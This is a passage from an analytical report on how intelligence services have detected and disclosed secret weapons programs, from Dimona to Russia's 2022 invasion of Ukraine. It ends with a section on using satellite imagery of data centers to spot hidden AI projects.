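| Iranian plant at Fordow | 2007 or earlier | Early 2009 | September 2009 | Not public | Became a declared plant |
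| Syrian reactor | Before 2005 | Spring 2007 | April 2008 | Photographs from an official's computer | Israel bombed it in September 2007 |
| North Korean enrichment hall | April 2009 | November 2010 | November 2010 | North Korea showed it to visitors | North Korea kept expanding |

In most of these cases, outsiders suspected a weapons program well before they could confirm one. Satellite and aerial pictures raised suspicions about the Soviet germ weapons program and the Syrian building, but it took inside information to establish what they were. The Kalahari was the only case that outsiders settled almost entirely with satellites.

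Biopreparat operated for about 16 years before any Western government understood it, and Iraq's enrichment program for about ten. After detection, the public found out within a week in the South African case, after about a year in the Syrian case and after about three years in the Soviet case. Only the Soviet Union, in 1977, found a real site and announced it promptly and voluntarily, and that site belonged to a third country, South Africa.

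Two other cases show how much detection can depend on what the target knows about its watchers. In May 1998 India exploded several nuclear devices underground, and the United States learned of the first tests from India's announcement. American officials had used satellite photographs to talk India out of a test in 1995, which helped the Indians work out what they had to hide. In October 2003, by contrast, American and British intelligence tracked centrifuge parts from Malaysia to a ship bound for Libya and had it diverted to Italy. Libya was already in secret talks with the two governments, and it gave up its nuclear program that December.

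### Attempts to keep score

These cases don't show how often intelligence succeeds, because most of them became famous for going unusually well or badly. Friedman (2013), in *Assessing estimative accuracy*, points out that American intelligence agencies have never systematically measured how often their estimates are right. They review how well analysts write their reports, and they investigate conspicuous failures. Outside scholars have therefore done the counting, mostly for nuclear weapons and mostly from declassified American files.

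*Misestimation* (2014), by Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount, compared American estimates of nuclear weapons programs with what each country actually achieved. An early version, *Misunderestimation* (2006), covered 16 of the 25 states that had reportedly tried to develop nuclear weapons. It concluded that the United States had overestimated programs much more often than it had underestimated them or judged them correctly. According to Koch's *Weapons grade*, by 2010 Montgomery counted overestimates in nine of the 16 countries, including Libya, North Korea and Iran. Montgomery thought existing policy was often to blame, and noted that American warnings about North Korea became more ominous as relations got worse.

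The North Korean case also shows how hard it is to judge the accuracy of such estimates, since the truth about a secret program may not come out for years. In 2010 Montgomery considered the American warnings about North Korean enrichment dubious, but that November North Korea showed Hecker its enrichment hall.

In *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, Miller (2021) instead examined whether American analysts correctly judged other countries' intentions to acquire nuclear weapons. The sample was 199 testable judgments from estimates written between 1957 and 1966. Miller left out another 54 that used words such as "could" or "might" and so could not be proved wrong. A judgment counted as correct if analysts gave an event odds above 50 percent and it happened, or odds below 50 percent and it did not. Close to 80 percent of the 199 judgments were correct.

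That average includes a sharp improvement. According to the article's online appendix, analysts were right 39 percent of the time in 1957, 56 percent in 1958 and 92 percent in 1960. The most common kind of mistake also changed. The appendix's figures imply that in 1957 and 1958 analysts made 18 false predictions that a country would pursue nuclear weapons and only four that it would not. In the 1960s they made eight errors of the first kind and 13 of the second.

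Miller argues that the judgments improved because the agencies learned from their early failures. Better satellites are a less likely explanation, because the judgments improved most for the European allies and Japan, and the first American spy satellites mostly photographed other countries. But Miller's sample provides little evidence about how well agencies find hidden sites. Of the 199 judgments, 40 are about West Germany and Japan, where American officials had plenty of contacts.

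Alex Bollfrass studied how accurately American, British, and East and West German intelligence tracked nuclear programs during the Cold War. In an article for Good Authority, Bollfrass reports that American and British estimates were correct well over 90 percent of the time, while those of continental European agencies were wrong half the time. Agencies underestimated a country's progress more often than they overestimated it, by ten to one since the 1960s. By this count, the exaggeration of Iraq's weapons in 2003 was a rare exception.

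Bollfrass also found that analysts did worse with large, complex programs and with programs that relied heavily on imports. Foreign purchases made Libya's program easier to follow, but American and British intelligence watched A. Q. Khan import equipment for Pakistan and still underestimated Pakistan's progress. Intelligence was better where IAEA inspections were stricter. Even inspectors who only check the accounts of declared plants make it harder to hide weapons work elsewhere.

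Schneider (2020), in *Predicting nuclear weapons proliferation*, came to a much less favorable conclusion about forecasts. Schneider compared 12 declassified American assessments of the worldwide spread of nuclear weapons, dated from 1957 to 1991, with what happened over the following five or ten years. Eight greatly overestimated how many states would seek or acquire the bomb. Three slightly underestimated it, in one the errors canceled out, and none was right about every country.

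Schneider checked whether the analysts' warnings had prompted governments to stop the programs, which would have made the forecasts look wrong, and found that this effect did not change the results.

### Underestimating programs and overpredicting the bomb

Bollfrass found that intelligence agencies usually underestimate the nuclear progress of particular countries, including work already done. Schneider found that they usually overpredict how many countries will choose to go nuclear. Both can be right, because an agency can overlook a workshop that exists today and still expect too many governments to want a bomb in ten years' time.

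Secrecy encourages both errors. Governments hide their weapons work, so analysts miss some of it. Governments also hide their intentions, or have not yet made up their minds, so analysts have to guess. Schneider argues that without good evidence of intentions, analysts rely on what they can see, such as reactors and trained engineers, and assume that a country able to build a bomb will eventually want one. In 1974 American agencies had "no reliable information" about Taiwan's nuclear plans but predicted that it would probably build a bomb by the mid-1980s, which it never did. In a 1985 review, the National Intelligence Council, which approves the most important American estimates, complained that such projections gave proliferation an "air of technological inevitability."

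The problem was smaller when analysts had good sources. By 1960 they knew and reported that the governments of West Germany and Sweden had no plans to develop nuclear weapons, although both countries were becoming more capable of building them.

The results also depend on the method of scoring. Miller graded the 1974 estimate country by country and found 89 percent of its testable judgments correct, whereas Schneider counts the mid-1970s estimates as alarmist. Suppose, for example, that an estimate covers 20 countries, only one of which will build a bomb. The analysts name that country and two others. They are right about 18 of the 20, or 90 percent, but have predicted three times as many new nuclear powers as appear.

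Montgomery and Mount's result is harder to reconcile with Bollfrass's. They also studied individual countries, but found that overestimates were typical. The difference may be partly due to the samples, since Montgomery and Mount concentrated on states that had tried to get the bomb, while Bollfrass scored estimates from four countries' agencies. The researchers may also have disagreed about what a country had achieved at the time. Given these conflicting results, it would be rash to assume that American intelligence always errs in one direction.

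### Treaties, case histories and a Pentagon panel

Besides the IAEA's inspections, Baker reviewed the monitoring of treaties that limit American and Soviet or Russian arsenals and treaties that ban nuclear tests. The strongest of these monitoring systems also had no known major failure, and they caught the few known attempts at serious cheating, such as the development of a banned type of missile. Even when the older nuclear inspections missed undeclared facilities, someone discovered the weapons program or the state abandoned it before it produced a bomb.

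The treaties helped monitors by giving them lists to check and often access to the sites. Rival services searching for a secret project usually have neither.

*The Nuclear Proliferation Challenge* (Sokolski, 2018), published in the CIA's journal, concluded that when the United States failed to act effectively, a lack of timely intelligence was rarely the reason. American agencies understood Pakistan's progress well, for instance, but policymakers had other priorities. Washington acted early and successfully against the programs in Taiwan and South Korea. The report drew on eight cases written up by historians, whose drafts were criticized by former officials who had worked on them. Six concerned nuclear programs in India, Pakistan, Israel, Taiwan, South Korea and Libya, and two concerned rockets in Argentina and South Africa.

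The United States knew a good deal in all eight cases, so they can't show how often it knew nothing. Sokolski acknowledges some misses, including South Africa's test site in 1977 and the early construction of the Syrian reactor.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, was much more pessimistic. Its three-year study concluded that the abilities needed to find undeclared facilities and covert operations were "either inadequate, or more often, do not exist," according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Pentagon study finds agencies ill-equipped to detect emerging nuclear nations* (2014). The board expected satellites to be of limited use in the future and suggested looking for scientists and engineers who were emailing each other about nuclear technology or searching for it online. Bruce Riedel, a former CIA expert on proliferation, said that the United States had found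 secret weapons programs "at the last moment, if we found them at all."

The board assessed whether the agencies were ready to find hidden work and did not calculate an error rate. Its pessimism is compatible with Bollfrass's high scores because most countries are not hiding a weapons program at any given time. An agency that never suspected any country would therefore be right about nearly all of them, even though it would miss every hidden program.

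### Programs that nobody found

Every real program in the table eventually came to light, because historians can list only the programs they know about. If a state ran a secret program and closed it down without outsiders ever learning of it, historians cannot count it as a miss, so the table may make detection look more reliable than it was.

Suppose that 20 states ran secret weapons programs. Suppose also that foreign intelligence services found eight of them, four more came out later because a government confessed or lost a war, and the other eight never became known. Historians would calculate that intelligence services had found eight of 12 programs, or 67 percent, when the true figure was eight of 20, or 40 percent.

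The missing programs probably tend to be smaller and shorter than the known ones, and more of them are probably biological than nuclear. South Africa's bombs came fairly close to going unconfirmed. The CIA believed the country had a weapons program, but if de Klerk had destroyed the six bombs and said nothing, historians might still be arguing about whether they had existed. Even the number of nuclear attempts is uncertain. The 2006 version of Montgomery and Mount's study put it at 25, while Schneider counts about 35 states that at some point took steps toward nuclear weapons.

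Capture-recapture, a method biologists use to estimate fish populations, could in principle estimate how many secret weapons programs intelligence services have missed. For example, if two services searched independently and found six and five programs, with three on both lists, the estimated total would be 6 × 5 ÷ 3 = 10. Together they would have found eight, leaving about two undetected. In practice, services keep their lists secret. Their searches are also hardly independent, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

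Other biases make intelligence look worse than it is. Investigators study notorious failures, as Friedman notes, while many successes stay classified. Intelligence also gets no credit for the programs it deterred. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, explain that states adapt to the risk of detection. A government that expects to get caught may build up a legal civilian industry and put off any decision about weapons, while one that thinks it can escape notice is more likely to work in secret. The secret programs on record may therefore come disproportionately from states that had good reason to think they could hide them.

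Nobody knows how far these biases offset each other, so no one can apply a historical detection rate to the next program with confidence.

### What an alarm or a silence is worth

Even a known detection rate would need careful handling. Suppose that 10 percent of a certain group of states have a secret program. An intelligence service raises the alarm about 60 percent of the states that have one, and mistakenly about 5 percent of those that do not. Out of 1,000 such states, the results would be:

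| | Alarm | Silence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret program | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| No program | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 105 | 895 | 1,000 |

If the service raises an alarm, the chance that the state has a program is 60 out of 105, or about 57 percent. That is far above the original 10 percent, but more than four in ten alarms are still false. Although the false alarm rate is low, there are nine times as many states without programs as with them. If the service stays silent, the chance falls to 40 out of 895, or about 4.5 percent. That is a little less than half the original chance, but it may still be too high if the hidden program could kill millions of people.

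A second service with the same error rates would help a great deal if it used its own sources. Two independent alarms would raise the probability to about 94 percent, and two independent silences would lower it to about 1.9 percent. If the second service repeated claims from the first one's source, as several services did with Curveball's stories about Iraq, the probability after two alarms would stay at 57 percent.

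A 60 percent detection rate is too high if it comes from a record that leaves out undiscovered programs. If the service actually detects only 30 percent of programs, its silence lowers the probability only from 10 percent to about 7.6 percent.

### Why missile silos are easier to watch than fermenters

The detection rate also depends on the weapon. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain much of the variation by how easily outsiders can distinguish military from civilian use, and by how closely a technology is integrated into ordinary industry. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) summarizes their comparison of missile silos with biotechnology. A silo is large, stays in one place and has an obvious military purpose, so a satellite can find and count it. A fermenter's purpose is not obvious, and the factory around it may be full of legitimate trade secrets.

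The cases in the table fit this explanation fairly well. The Kalahari shafts looked like a nuclear test site and very little else, and the Syrian reactor was distinctive until the Syrians disguised it. Centrifuges are more ambiguous because they can enrich uranium for either a power station or a bomb. Biopreparat was the hardest of these programs to recognize.

A program can also be easier to detect at one stage than at another. Allison and Herzog note that making plutonium or enriched uranium often requires large facilities or releases detectable traces, while a state can finish a weapon in small, scattered laboratories. Inspectors therefore concentrate on the nuclear material.

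When outsiders can't tell what a building is for, inspectors could go inside to find out. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control often breaks down over this kind of access, and that this explains why agreements are so rare. A state will accept limits on its weapons only if it can check that its rival is keeping to them. But an inspector who sees enough to be sure may also learn where the rival's defenses are weak, which would be useful in a war. If the state needs more access than its rival can safely allow, the two won't reach an agreement, even if both would have preferred limits to an arms race.

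The 1963 test ban talks faced both difficulties. Seismometers could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect suspicious sites. Daley recounts that Washington asked for seven inspections a year and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three. Inspections would have been reassuring but would also have created opportunities for spying. The two sides also disagreed about other matters, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could monitor without entering the other's territory.

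Biological weapons are an even harder case. Negotiators tried for years to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, but the talks failed amid disputes over commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls. Daley thinks ordinary politics was partly responsible, and that the nature of the technology made the politics harder. Spies can look where inspectors may not go because they don't need the other side's permission. But a spy's photograph of a fermenter is as ambiguous as an inspector's view of it, and a spy cannot return the next day to take a sample.

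## Whether governments publish what they find, and whether they are believed

A government that has correctly identified a rival's secret program must still decide whether to disclose it. Many have said nothing, mainly to protect their sources, to keep other states from breaking the same rules, or to use the information themselves. Governments that do speak up may not be believed, because rivals also make false accusations.

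### Protecting sources and methods

A state that publishes intelligence may get a violator punished, but it also teaches the violator how to avoid detection next time. The political scientists Carnegie and Carson call this a "disclosure dilemma" in *Secrets in Global Governance*. In their example from the Yugoslav wars of the 1990s, Germany released drone photographs that alerted Serbian leaders, who then had mass graves destroyed to scatter the evidence.

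In its most famous disclosure, the United States released aerial photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba in October 1962, which won President John F. Kennedy wide support. The following March, the director of the CIA circulated a damage assessment, cited by Carnegie and Carson, which concluded that the disclosures had impaired American intelligence collection. Another memorandum that month warned that the Soviets would now know "exactly what mistakes to avoid."

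A government can leave out the details that would give away its methods, but then outsiders have less reason to believe it. The dilemma disappears if the target already knows how others are watching it, as with the Soviet satellites over the Kalahari, or cannot hide any better.

An international body can also make disclosure less risky by studying the evidence in private and publishing only its conclusions. The United States at first refused to give the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal its intelligence on senior leaders. After the tribunal adopted rules to protect confidential material, American intelligence helped prosecutors indict the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević.

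Carnegie and Carson (2019) tested this idea on the IAEA in *The Disclosure Dilemma*. They collected new data on the intelligence that states gave the agency and examined every known case of nuclear proliferation. States shared more after the IAEA became better at protecting intelligence, and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to confidentiality, because the discovery of Iraq's program in 1991 both prompted the agency to make more use of intelligence and gave governments a new reason to provide it.

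Confidential sharing has a drawback too, because a state can influence whom the inspectors investigate by passing on evidence against its enemies and withholding evidence against its friends.

### How the IAEA checks intelligence

*International Verification and Intelligence* (Acton 2014) notes that intelligence services can direct inspectors to a secret site, and that inspectors can confirm what is there because states accept them as legitimate. Tips from other states and organizations make up a very small part of what the IAEA knows, according to its *Information collection and evaluation*. IAEA staff first validate a tip, then compare it with the accused state's declarations, open sources and the agency's other information. They question the state and follow up if its answers are unsatisfactory.

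The agency can judge a tip best when it already knows the country well. In a recorded discussion published by PNNL, an American government laboratory, one participant says that the key to judging intelligence is a "coherent picture," and that the agency's deep knowledge was its great strength in 2002. Its inspectors had by then spent years in Iraq, which helps explain why they recognized the Niger documents as forgeries so quickly. They would have much less to compare a tip with in a country they had barely visited.

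Secrecy makes intelligence harder to check. Hibbs (2012) explains in *Intel Inside* that a state may degrade a photograph before handing it over to hide what its cameras can do, which also makes the photograph harder to authenticate. The accused state may not see all the evidence either. In a 2009 statement on its Iran reports, the IAEA said it had told its board about all the outside information that it had corroborated and had the providers' permission to share with Iran.

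Iran has used this as a reason to refuse cooperation. It dismissed one set of requests as the product of intelligence services' "fabricated information," according to Russia in Global Affairs. Russian diplomats have also accused the IAEA of practicing "intelligence-driven" safeguards. Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official, makes a related criticism in an interview with Gevorgyan (2026), in *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure*. He says the agency cannot independently verify intelligence, so a tip can justify questions, but the agency needs other evidence before it goes further.

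The IAEA has nevertheless judged the most important claims fairly well. Hibbs contrasts two of its directors. Mohamed ElBaradei rejected the intelligence on Iraq in 2003, while his successor, Yukiya Amano, accepted much of the intelligence on Iran in 2011. Later evidence broadly supported both judgments.

### Protecting the rules

Publicizing a violation can also weaken the rule that was broken. *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (Carnegie and Carson, 2018) describes two ways this can happen. Under what it calls the pessimism mechanism, a state learns that violations are more common than it thought and concludes that it would suffer little disgrace for committing one. Under the threat mechanism, a state learns that a neighbor is building a dangerous weapon and builds one to defend itself.

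Their mathematical model has an enforcer, a violator and an onlooker. The violator secretly starts a bomb program. The enforcer has the best intelligence, so it finds the program and decides whether to publish its findings. If it publishes, the violator can give up the program and escape punishment, or continue and accept punishment. The onlooker has obeyed the rules so far and knows about the violation only if the enforcer reveals it. The onlooker then decides whether to build a bomb too.

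The enforcer wants as many states as possible to obey, and it pays a small cost if it hides a violation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each obedient state is worth 10 points to the enforcer and that hiding costs 1 point. Its scores are:

| | Onlooker would copy a known violator | Onlooker would not |
|---|---|---|
| Violator would back down if exposed | Publish 20, hide 9 | Publish 20, hide 9 |
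| Violator would carry on | Publish 0, hide 9 | Publish 10, hide 9 |

Publishing is better in three of the four situations. The enforcer should hide a violation only if it cannot stop the violator and expects the onlooker to follow the violator's example.

Hiding a violation keeps the onlooker from arming itself only while the onlooker takes the enforcer's silence to mean that its neighbor probably has no bomb. Suppose the onlooker gains 10 points from obeying, 6 from having a bomb, and another 8 if the bomb matches a neighbor's. It will obey if it knows the neighbor has no bomb (10 against 6) and arm itself if it knows the neighbor has one (10 against 14). If it hears nothing, it has to judge the odds. Obeying leaves it 4 points better off if the neighbor has no bomb and 4 points worse off if the neighbor has one, so it will obey as long as it thinks the chance of a secret bomb is below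 one half. If the enforcer is known to hide violations, the onlooker may put that chance above one half, and could then arm itself against a bomb that does not exist.

The formal model captures the threat mechanism better than the pessimism mechanism. To keep the mathematics simple, it assumes that a state's benefit from obeying does not depend on how many others obey. The case for the pessimism mechanism therefore comes mostly from sociology and government archives.

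Those archives contain both ideas. A 1975 CIA study recommended delaying "successive nuclear debuts," because countries would react less strongly to a suspected bomb than to a demonstrated one. A 1985 American assessment said the norm against nuclear weapons might become psychologically harder to break the longer it went "overtly unbroken."

Carnegie and Carson then examined how the United States treated 13 secret programs. By their count, it hid what it knew about five: Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa, and Iraq before 1990. In each case officials thought they could not reverse the program and feared that other countries would follow. The United States publicized the other eight. It expected to stop South Korea's program, for example, because that country depended on American protection, loans and trade. It publicized Brazil's, which it had little hope of stopping, because it did not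 expect a regional arms race. All 13 cases fit their prediction, although they concede that the United States had several reasons to keep quiet about Pakistan.

This result overstates how often the public learned the truth, because it also counts as publicity cases in which Washington told another government privately. In the South Korean case, American officials quietly consulted nuclear suppliers and leaked to newspapers, but avoided openly accusing their ally. The count also simplifies the South African case, in which President Carter publicly discussed the Kalahari site after Moscow had revealed it.

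Governments' motives for silence are hard to separate. Carnegie and Carson use Washington's silence about Pakistan in 1978 as an example of the disclosure dilemma in their book, but in their article they treat the same silence as evidence that the United States was protecting the rules. Friendly relations could also explain some of the pattern. Carnegie and Carson answer that India and Iraq were not American allies, but Washington backed Iraq against Iran for much of the 1980s.

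The model also includes only one informed state. If a rival of the enforcer discovers the same violation, the enforcer can no longer keep it secret on its own, as Washington learned in August 1977.

### Dimona

Israel's nuclear reactor at Dimona, in the Negev desert, shows how a government can let the public learn about a site while hiding what it knows about the site's purpose.

France agreed in October 1957 to supply Israel with a reactor and a secret underground plant for extracting plutonium. Norway sold Israel 20 tons of heavy water. *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* (Cohen and Burr, 2015) describes how American officials overlooked several clues. In April 1958 the head of Israel's Atomic Energy Commission told an American diplomat about plans for an "experimental" reactor. Analysts assumed he meant a small one that an American company was building. The following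 year, Norway's foreign ministry told an American official about the heavy water, but the record did not reach the CIA or senior State Department officials until December 1960.

The United States learned of the reactor in the summer of 1960, when an Israeli oil executive mentioned it to an employee of an American company, who told the embassy. That September the American ambassador asked about the construction site during a helicopter flight, and his Israeli host said it was a textile plant, which the host later admitted was "our story at the time."

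An American intelligence report of December 2, 1960 said that Israel's nuclear complex included a plutonium separation plant. Burr and Cohen (2024), in *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons*, know of no other American report that said so unequivocally. Later estimates treated the question as open until the late 1960s, and nobody has explained why the finding disappeared.

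The reactor became public knowledge that month, partly because John McCone, the chairman of the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission, leaked the story. On December 19 the defense secretary told President Eisenhower that "the plant is not for peaceful uses." The same day, the U.S. government publicly welcomed Israel's assurance that it did not intend to make nuclear weapons. Officials wanted Israel to accept inspections but preferred to press for them quietly. Eisenhower had only weeks left in office, and Israel had strong support in the United States.

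American scientists visited Dimona eight times between 1961 and 1969. Cohen and Burr (2025) write in *How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb* that the Israelis spent weeks preparing for each visit. The Israelis hid the six-story underground plant and presented Dimona as a training and research center. In 1965, 1966 and 1967 the visitors reported no evidence of weapons work. In March 1967 the State Department's intelligence bureau passed on a warning from sources in Tel Aviv that Israel had built a separation plant at Dimona or was about to finish one. The team that visited the next month stated flatly that no such plant existed. Weeks later, on the eve of the Six-Day War, Israel assembled its first two or three nuclear devices.

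Other countries' services did no better, according to the Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery*. West German intelligence was still looking for proof of Israeli weapons in 1985. East Germany had no friendly relations with Israel to protect, but its spies relied heavily on what they learned from West German officials.

By 1969 the United States had concluded that Israel had a bomb. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, saw no way to take it away and wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself." American officials feared that Arab states would seek Soviet nuclear protection or their own bombs, and that countries farther away would refuse to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which had not yet come into force. That September, Nixon and the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, made a secret deal. Israel would neither test nor announce its weapons,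 and Washington would stop pressing it to give them up. Newspapers reported on the Israeli bomb the next year, but no American president since has acknowledged it.

Carnegie and Carson's theory fits the papers of 1969 better than those of 1960, when the main concern was to avoid a quarrel with Israel. It is also unclear whether the silence did what Kissinger hoped. No Arab state has built a bomb, although Iraq, Libya and Syria later tried. Cohen and Burr think that if Washington had discovered the Israeli project a year or two earlier, it might have ended the project by pressing France and Norway while the work was still fragile.

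### Using the knowledge

During the Second World War, Soviet intelligence penetrated the Manhattan Project. The Soviet government kept what it learned secret because it wanted its own bomb.

Soviet spies passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material, according to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*. Two physicists, Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, separately supplied the design of the implosion bomb, in which explosives compress a core of plutonium. Soviet scientists copied it for their first bomb, which they tested in August 1949. Having two sources reassured them that the design was not an American trick, which mattered to managers who feared execution if the test failed. The scientists could probably have built a bomb within a few years without spies.

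The bomb design was valuable to Moscow partly because the Americans did not know it had leaked. An announcement would have led them to hunt for the spies, revealed Soviet interest in the bomb, and alerted Germany, which both countries were fighting. When President Harry Truman told Joseph Stalin about a powerful new weapon in July 1945, Stalin showed little surprise, and Truman apparently did not suspect that Stalin already knew.

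Hall told his contact that the Soviet Union "ought to be aware" of the bomb so that nobody could blackmail it after the war. The Soviet government preferred to build its own bomb rather than expose the project.

American aircraft collected radioactive debris from the Soviet test of 1949, and Truman announced the explosion within a month. Unlike Moscow a few years earlier, Washington already had the bomb and had little to gain by keeping the test secret. A state that is behind in a race has a stronger motive than the leader to steal quietly from its rival. But a leading state may also prefer to act in secret, as Israel did when it bombed the reactor at Al Kibar.

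### False and disputed accusations

In September 1981, Secretary of State Alexander Haig accused the Soviet Union and its allies of attacking people in Southeast Asia with fungal toxins. Refugees from Laos and Cambodia had described aircraft spraying a yellow substance that sickened and killed people. An American university laboratory reported finding the toxins on a leaf and stem from Cambodia, and later in other samples.

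The physical evidence Haig relied on for the charge of "yellow rain" did not hold up when other scientists examined it. The yellow spots were full of pollen, which American officials suggested the Soviets had added to help the poison work. Matthew Meselson and his colleagues showed that the pollen was empty, as if insects had digested it, and that the spots resembled the droppings of wild honeybees. In 1984 they stood under a shower of such droppings in Thailand. British and American military laboratories failed to find the toxins in many other samples, and American investigators re-interviewed refugees and found much of the testimony unreliable. The United States has never withdrawn the charge, and some researchers still think that attacks took place.

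Haig's accusation seems to have been mainly a mistake, whereas the Soviet story about AIDS was a deliberate lie. In July 1983 a pro-Soviet newspaper in India published an anonymous letter claiming that American scientists had created the disease at Fort Detrick, an Army laboratory in Maryland. Soviet media took up the story in 1985, and an East German biophysicist, Jakob Segal, made it sound scientific by claiming that the Americans had spliced two viruses together. The story spread to dozens of countries.

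Planting the story abroad hid the KGB's role, just as an exile group may have hidden a foreign service's part in exposing Natanz. Geneticists could refute the story without access to secrets. HIV descends from a chimpanzee virus that infected people early in the twentieth century, long before anyone could engineer a virus. Soviet scientists disowned the claim in 1987 under American pressure. In 1992 Yevgeny Primakov, the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service, acknowledged that Soviet intelligence had spread it. While the KGB was spreading the story, Soviet scientists at Biopreparat were engineering pathogens for weapons.

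Russia made a similar accusation after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. It said the United States was financing biological weapons research in Ukrainian laboratories and that birds and bats might carry the germs into Russia. The Pentagon had openly supported the laboratories for years to improve disease monitoring and secure dangerous samples. The documents Russia presented showed ordinary public health work, and the UN's disarmament chief told the Security Council that the UN knew of no biological weapons program in Ukraine.

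Russia was the first state to use the Biological Weapons Convention's complaint procedure, asking the Security Council to set up an investigation. In November 2022 Russia and China voted in favor, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. Russia's charge was baseless, but the vote shows how little the treaty would help a government whose charge was true.

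### The warnings before the invasion of Ukraine

In the months before Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States published an unusual amount of intelligence about Moscow's plans. In early December 2021 it told reporters that Russia was preparing an offensive with up to 175,000 troops. In January it said Moscow had sent saboteurs to stage an incident in eastern Ukraine as a pretext for invading. Britain named a Ukrainian politician it said Moscow was considering to lead a puppet government.

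Many people doubted the American warnings in early 2022 that Russia would invade Ukraine. On February 3 the State Department's spokesman, Ned Price, said that Russia planned to film a fake Ukrainian attack using corpses and actors. A reporter asked for the evidence, and Price replied that he had just provided it. French and German officials doubted that an invasion was coming, although Washington had shared intelligence with them. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, complained that the warnings were causing panic. Secretary of State Antony Blinken acknowledged the doubts left by faulty intelligence on Iraq when he described the expected attack to the Security Council on February 17. Russia denied planning to invade, but did so on February 24.

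The invasion confirmed the central warning but not every detail. The fake video never appeared, perhaps because the announcement had spoiled the plan or because the report was wrong. American officials also wrongly expected Kyiv to fall within days.

Washington could publish so much partly because it released conclusions and withheld the reports behind them. Intelligence about an attack also loses much of its value once the attack begins, so Washington had less reason to keep it secret. The warnings made it harder for Russia to blame Ukraine and helped Western governments prepare sanctions, but they did not stop the war.

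### What makes an accusation believable

An accusation means little if the accuser would have made it whether or not it was true. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that outsiders think there is a 10 percent chance that a state has a secret program. Its rival would accuse it 80 percent of the time if the program existed and 40 percent if it did not. The accusation then raises their estimate only to about 18 percent. Suppose a friend of the accused state then confirms the charge, which it would do 60 percent of the time if the program existed and 2 percent if it did not. Their estimate rises to about 87 percent. This is why it mattered so much in 1977 that the United States, Moscow's main opponent, confirmed the Soviet claim about the Kalahari site.

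Outsiders can also believe a rival they distrust if they can check the evidence themselves. Before the invasion of Ukraine, commercial satellite companies published pictures of Russian troops and field hospitals near the border, so newspapers could confirm the buildup without trusting the CIA. The pictures could not confirm President Vladimir Putin's intentions, which the French and Germans misjudged. Checkable evidence can also clear the accused. Scientists could refute the yellow rain charge because they had leaves to examine under a microscope, but nobody could test Price's claim about the fake video.

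When only specialists with access can check a claim, a neutral inspector can check it for everyone else, as the IAEA did after Iranian exiles revealed Natanz. The American scientists' visits to Dimona were much less useful as confirmation, because Israel controlled what the scientists saw and they reported to a government that wanted to avoid a public confrontation.

A confession is the most convincing confirmation, but governments seldom confess while they still have much to lose. The Soviet Union had already collapsed when Yeltsin admitted the truth about Sverdlovsk and Primakov admitted the truth about the AIDS story.

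## What a rival could learn about a hidden AI project

An intelligence service that suspects a hidden AI project has to find out whether it exists and how advanced it is. A project that uses a large data center is easier to detect, because the biggest data centers consume as much power as a small city and have to get rid of the heat. Its progress is harder to judge, because that depends on what the researchers have discovered and how well their latest system works.

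### Fans, generators and substations

Governments rarely publish what their satellites reveal about foreign AI. The best public guide to what satellites can show comes from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks data centers using commercial satellite images, building permits and company statements. Its *Methodology* describes three features that together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with large fans on the roof or beside the building, rows of diesel backup generators along its sides, and a substation connecting the site to the grid. In China the substation is often indoors, with only its cables visible.

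Because chips turn the electricity they use into heat, the cooling equipment also shows roughly how much power the computers can use. Analysts use the size and number of fans on each cooling unit to estimate how much heat it can remove, multiply by the number of units, and allow for heat from other equipment. At a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a total capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The cooling water flow listed in a permit document implies almost the same figure.

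Most estimates are rougher. Epoch AI thinks about 80 percent of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It has also made bigger mistakes. It once mistook one kind of cooling unit for another at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Some Amazon data centers can each hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside.

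In November 2025, Epoch AI's list covered an estimated 15 percent of the AI computing capacity that chipmakers had delivered worldwide, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By December 3, 2026, Epoch AI put its coverage at 46 percent of the capacity in use, though the true figure could be from 30 to 79 percent. The rest is not necessarily secret, because Epoch AI leaves out most sites that opened before 2024 and has not found many smaller ones.

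Its analysts usually start with a tip, such as a company announcement or a news report. They recognized Amazon's buildings in Madison County, Mississippi, only after reading that the company had data centers there. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* warns that even very large data centers may look too generic for analysts to find without knowing where to look. A government can search more systematically than a small research group, but it faces the same difficulty, because the people running a hidden AI project would not announce its location. In 1977 the United States needed a Soviet tip to know which part of the Kalahari to examine.

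Satellite images are better for checking what a developer says about a known site. In April 2025, a company building a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures were complete. A photograph from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations. Once a building is complete, ordinary pictures reveal much less about what happens there. Heat-sensing satellites might show whether it is running. A commercial one launched in March 2026 can distinguish features 3.5 meters across, but the Federation of American Scientists leaves testing this method on data centers to future research.

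### Huawei's campus at Horinger

Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, has one of the country's largest AI data centers at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Crews began clearing land there in October 2023, and the first building with AI equipment was running by June 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. A rival watching the site would have had about 20 months' notice.

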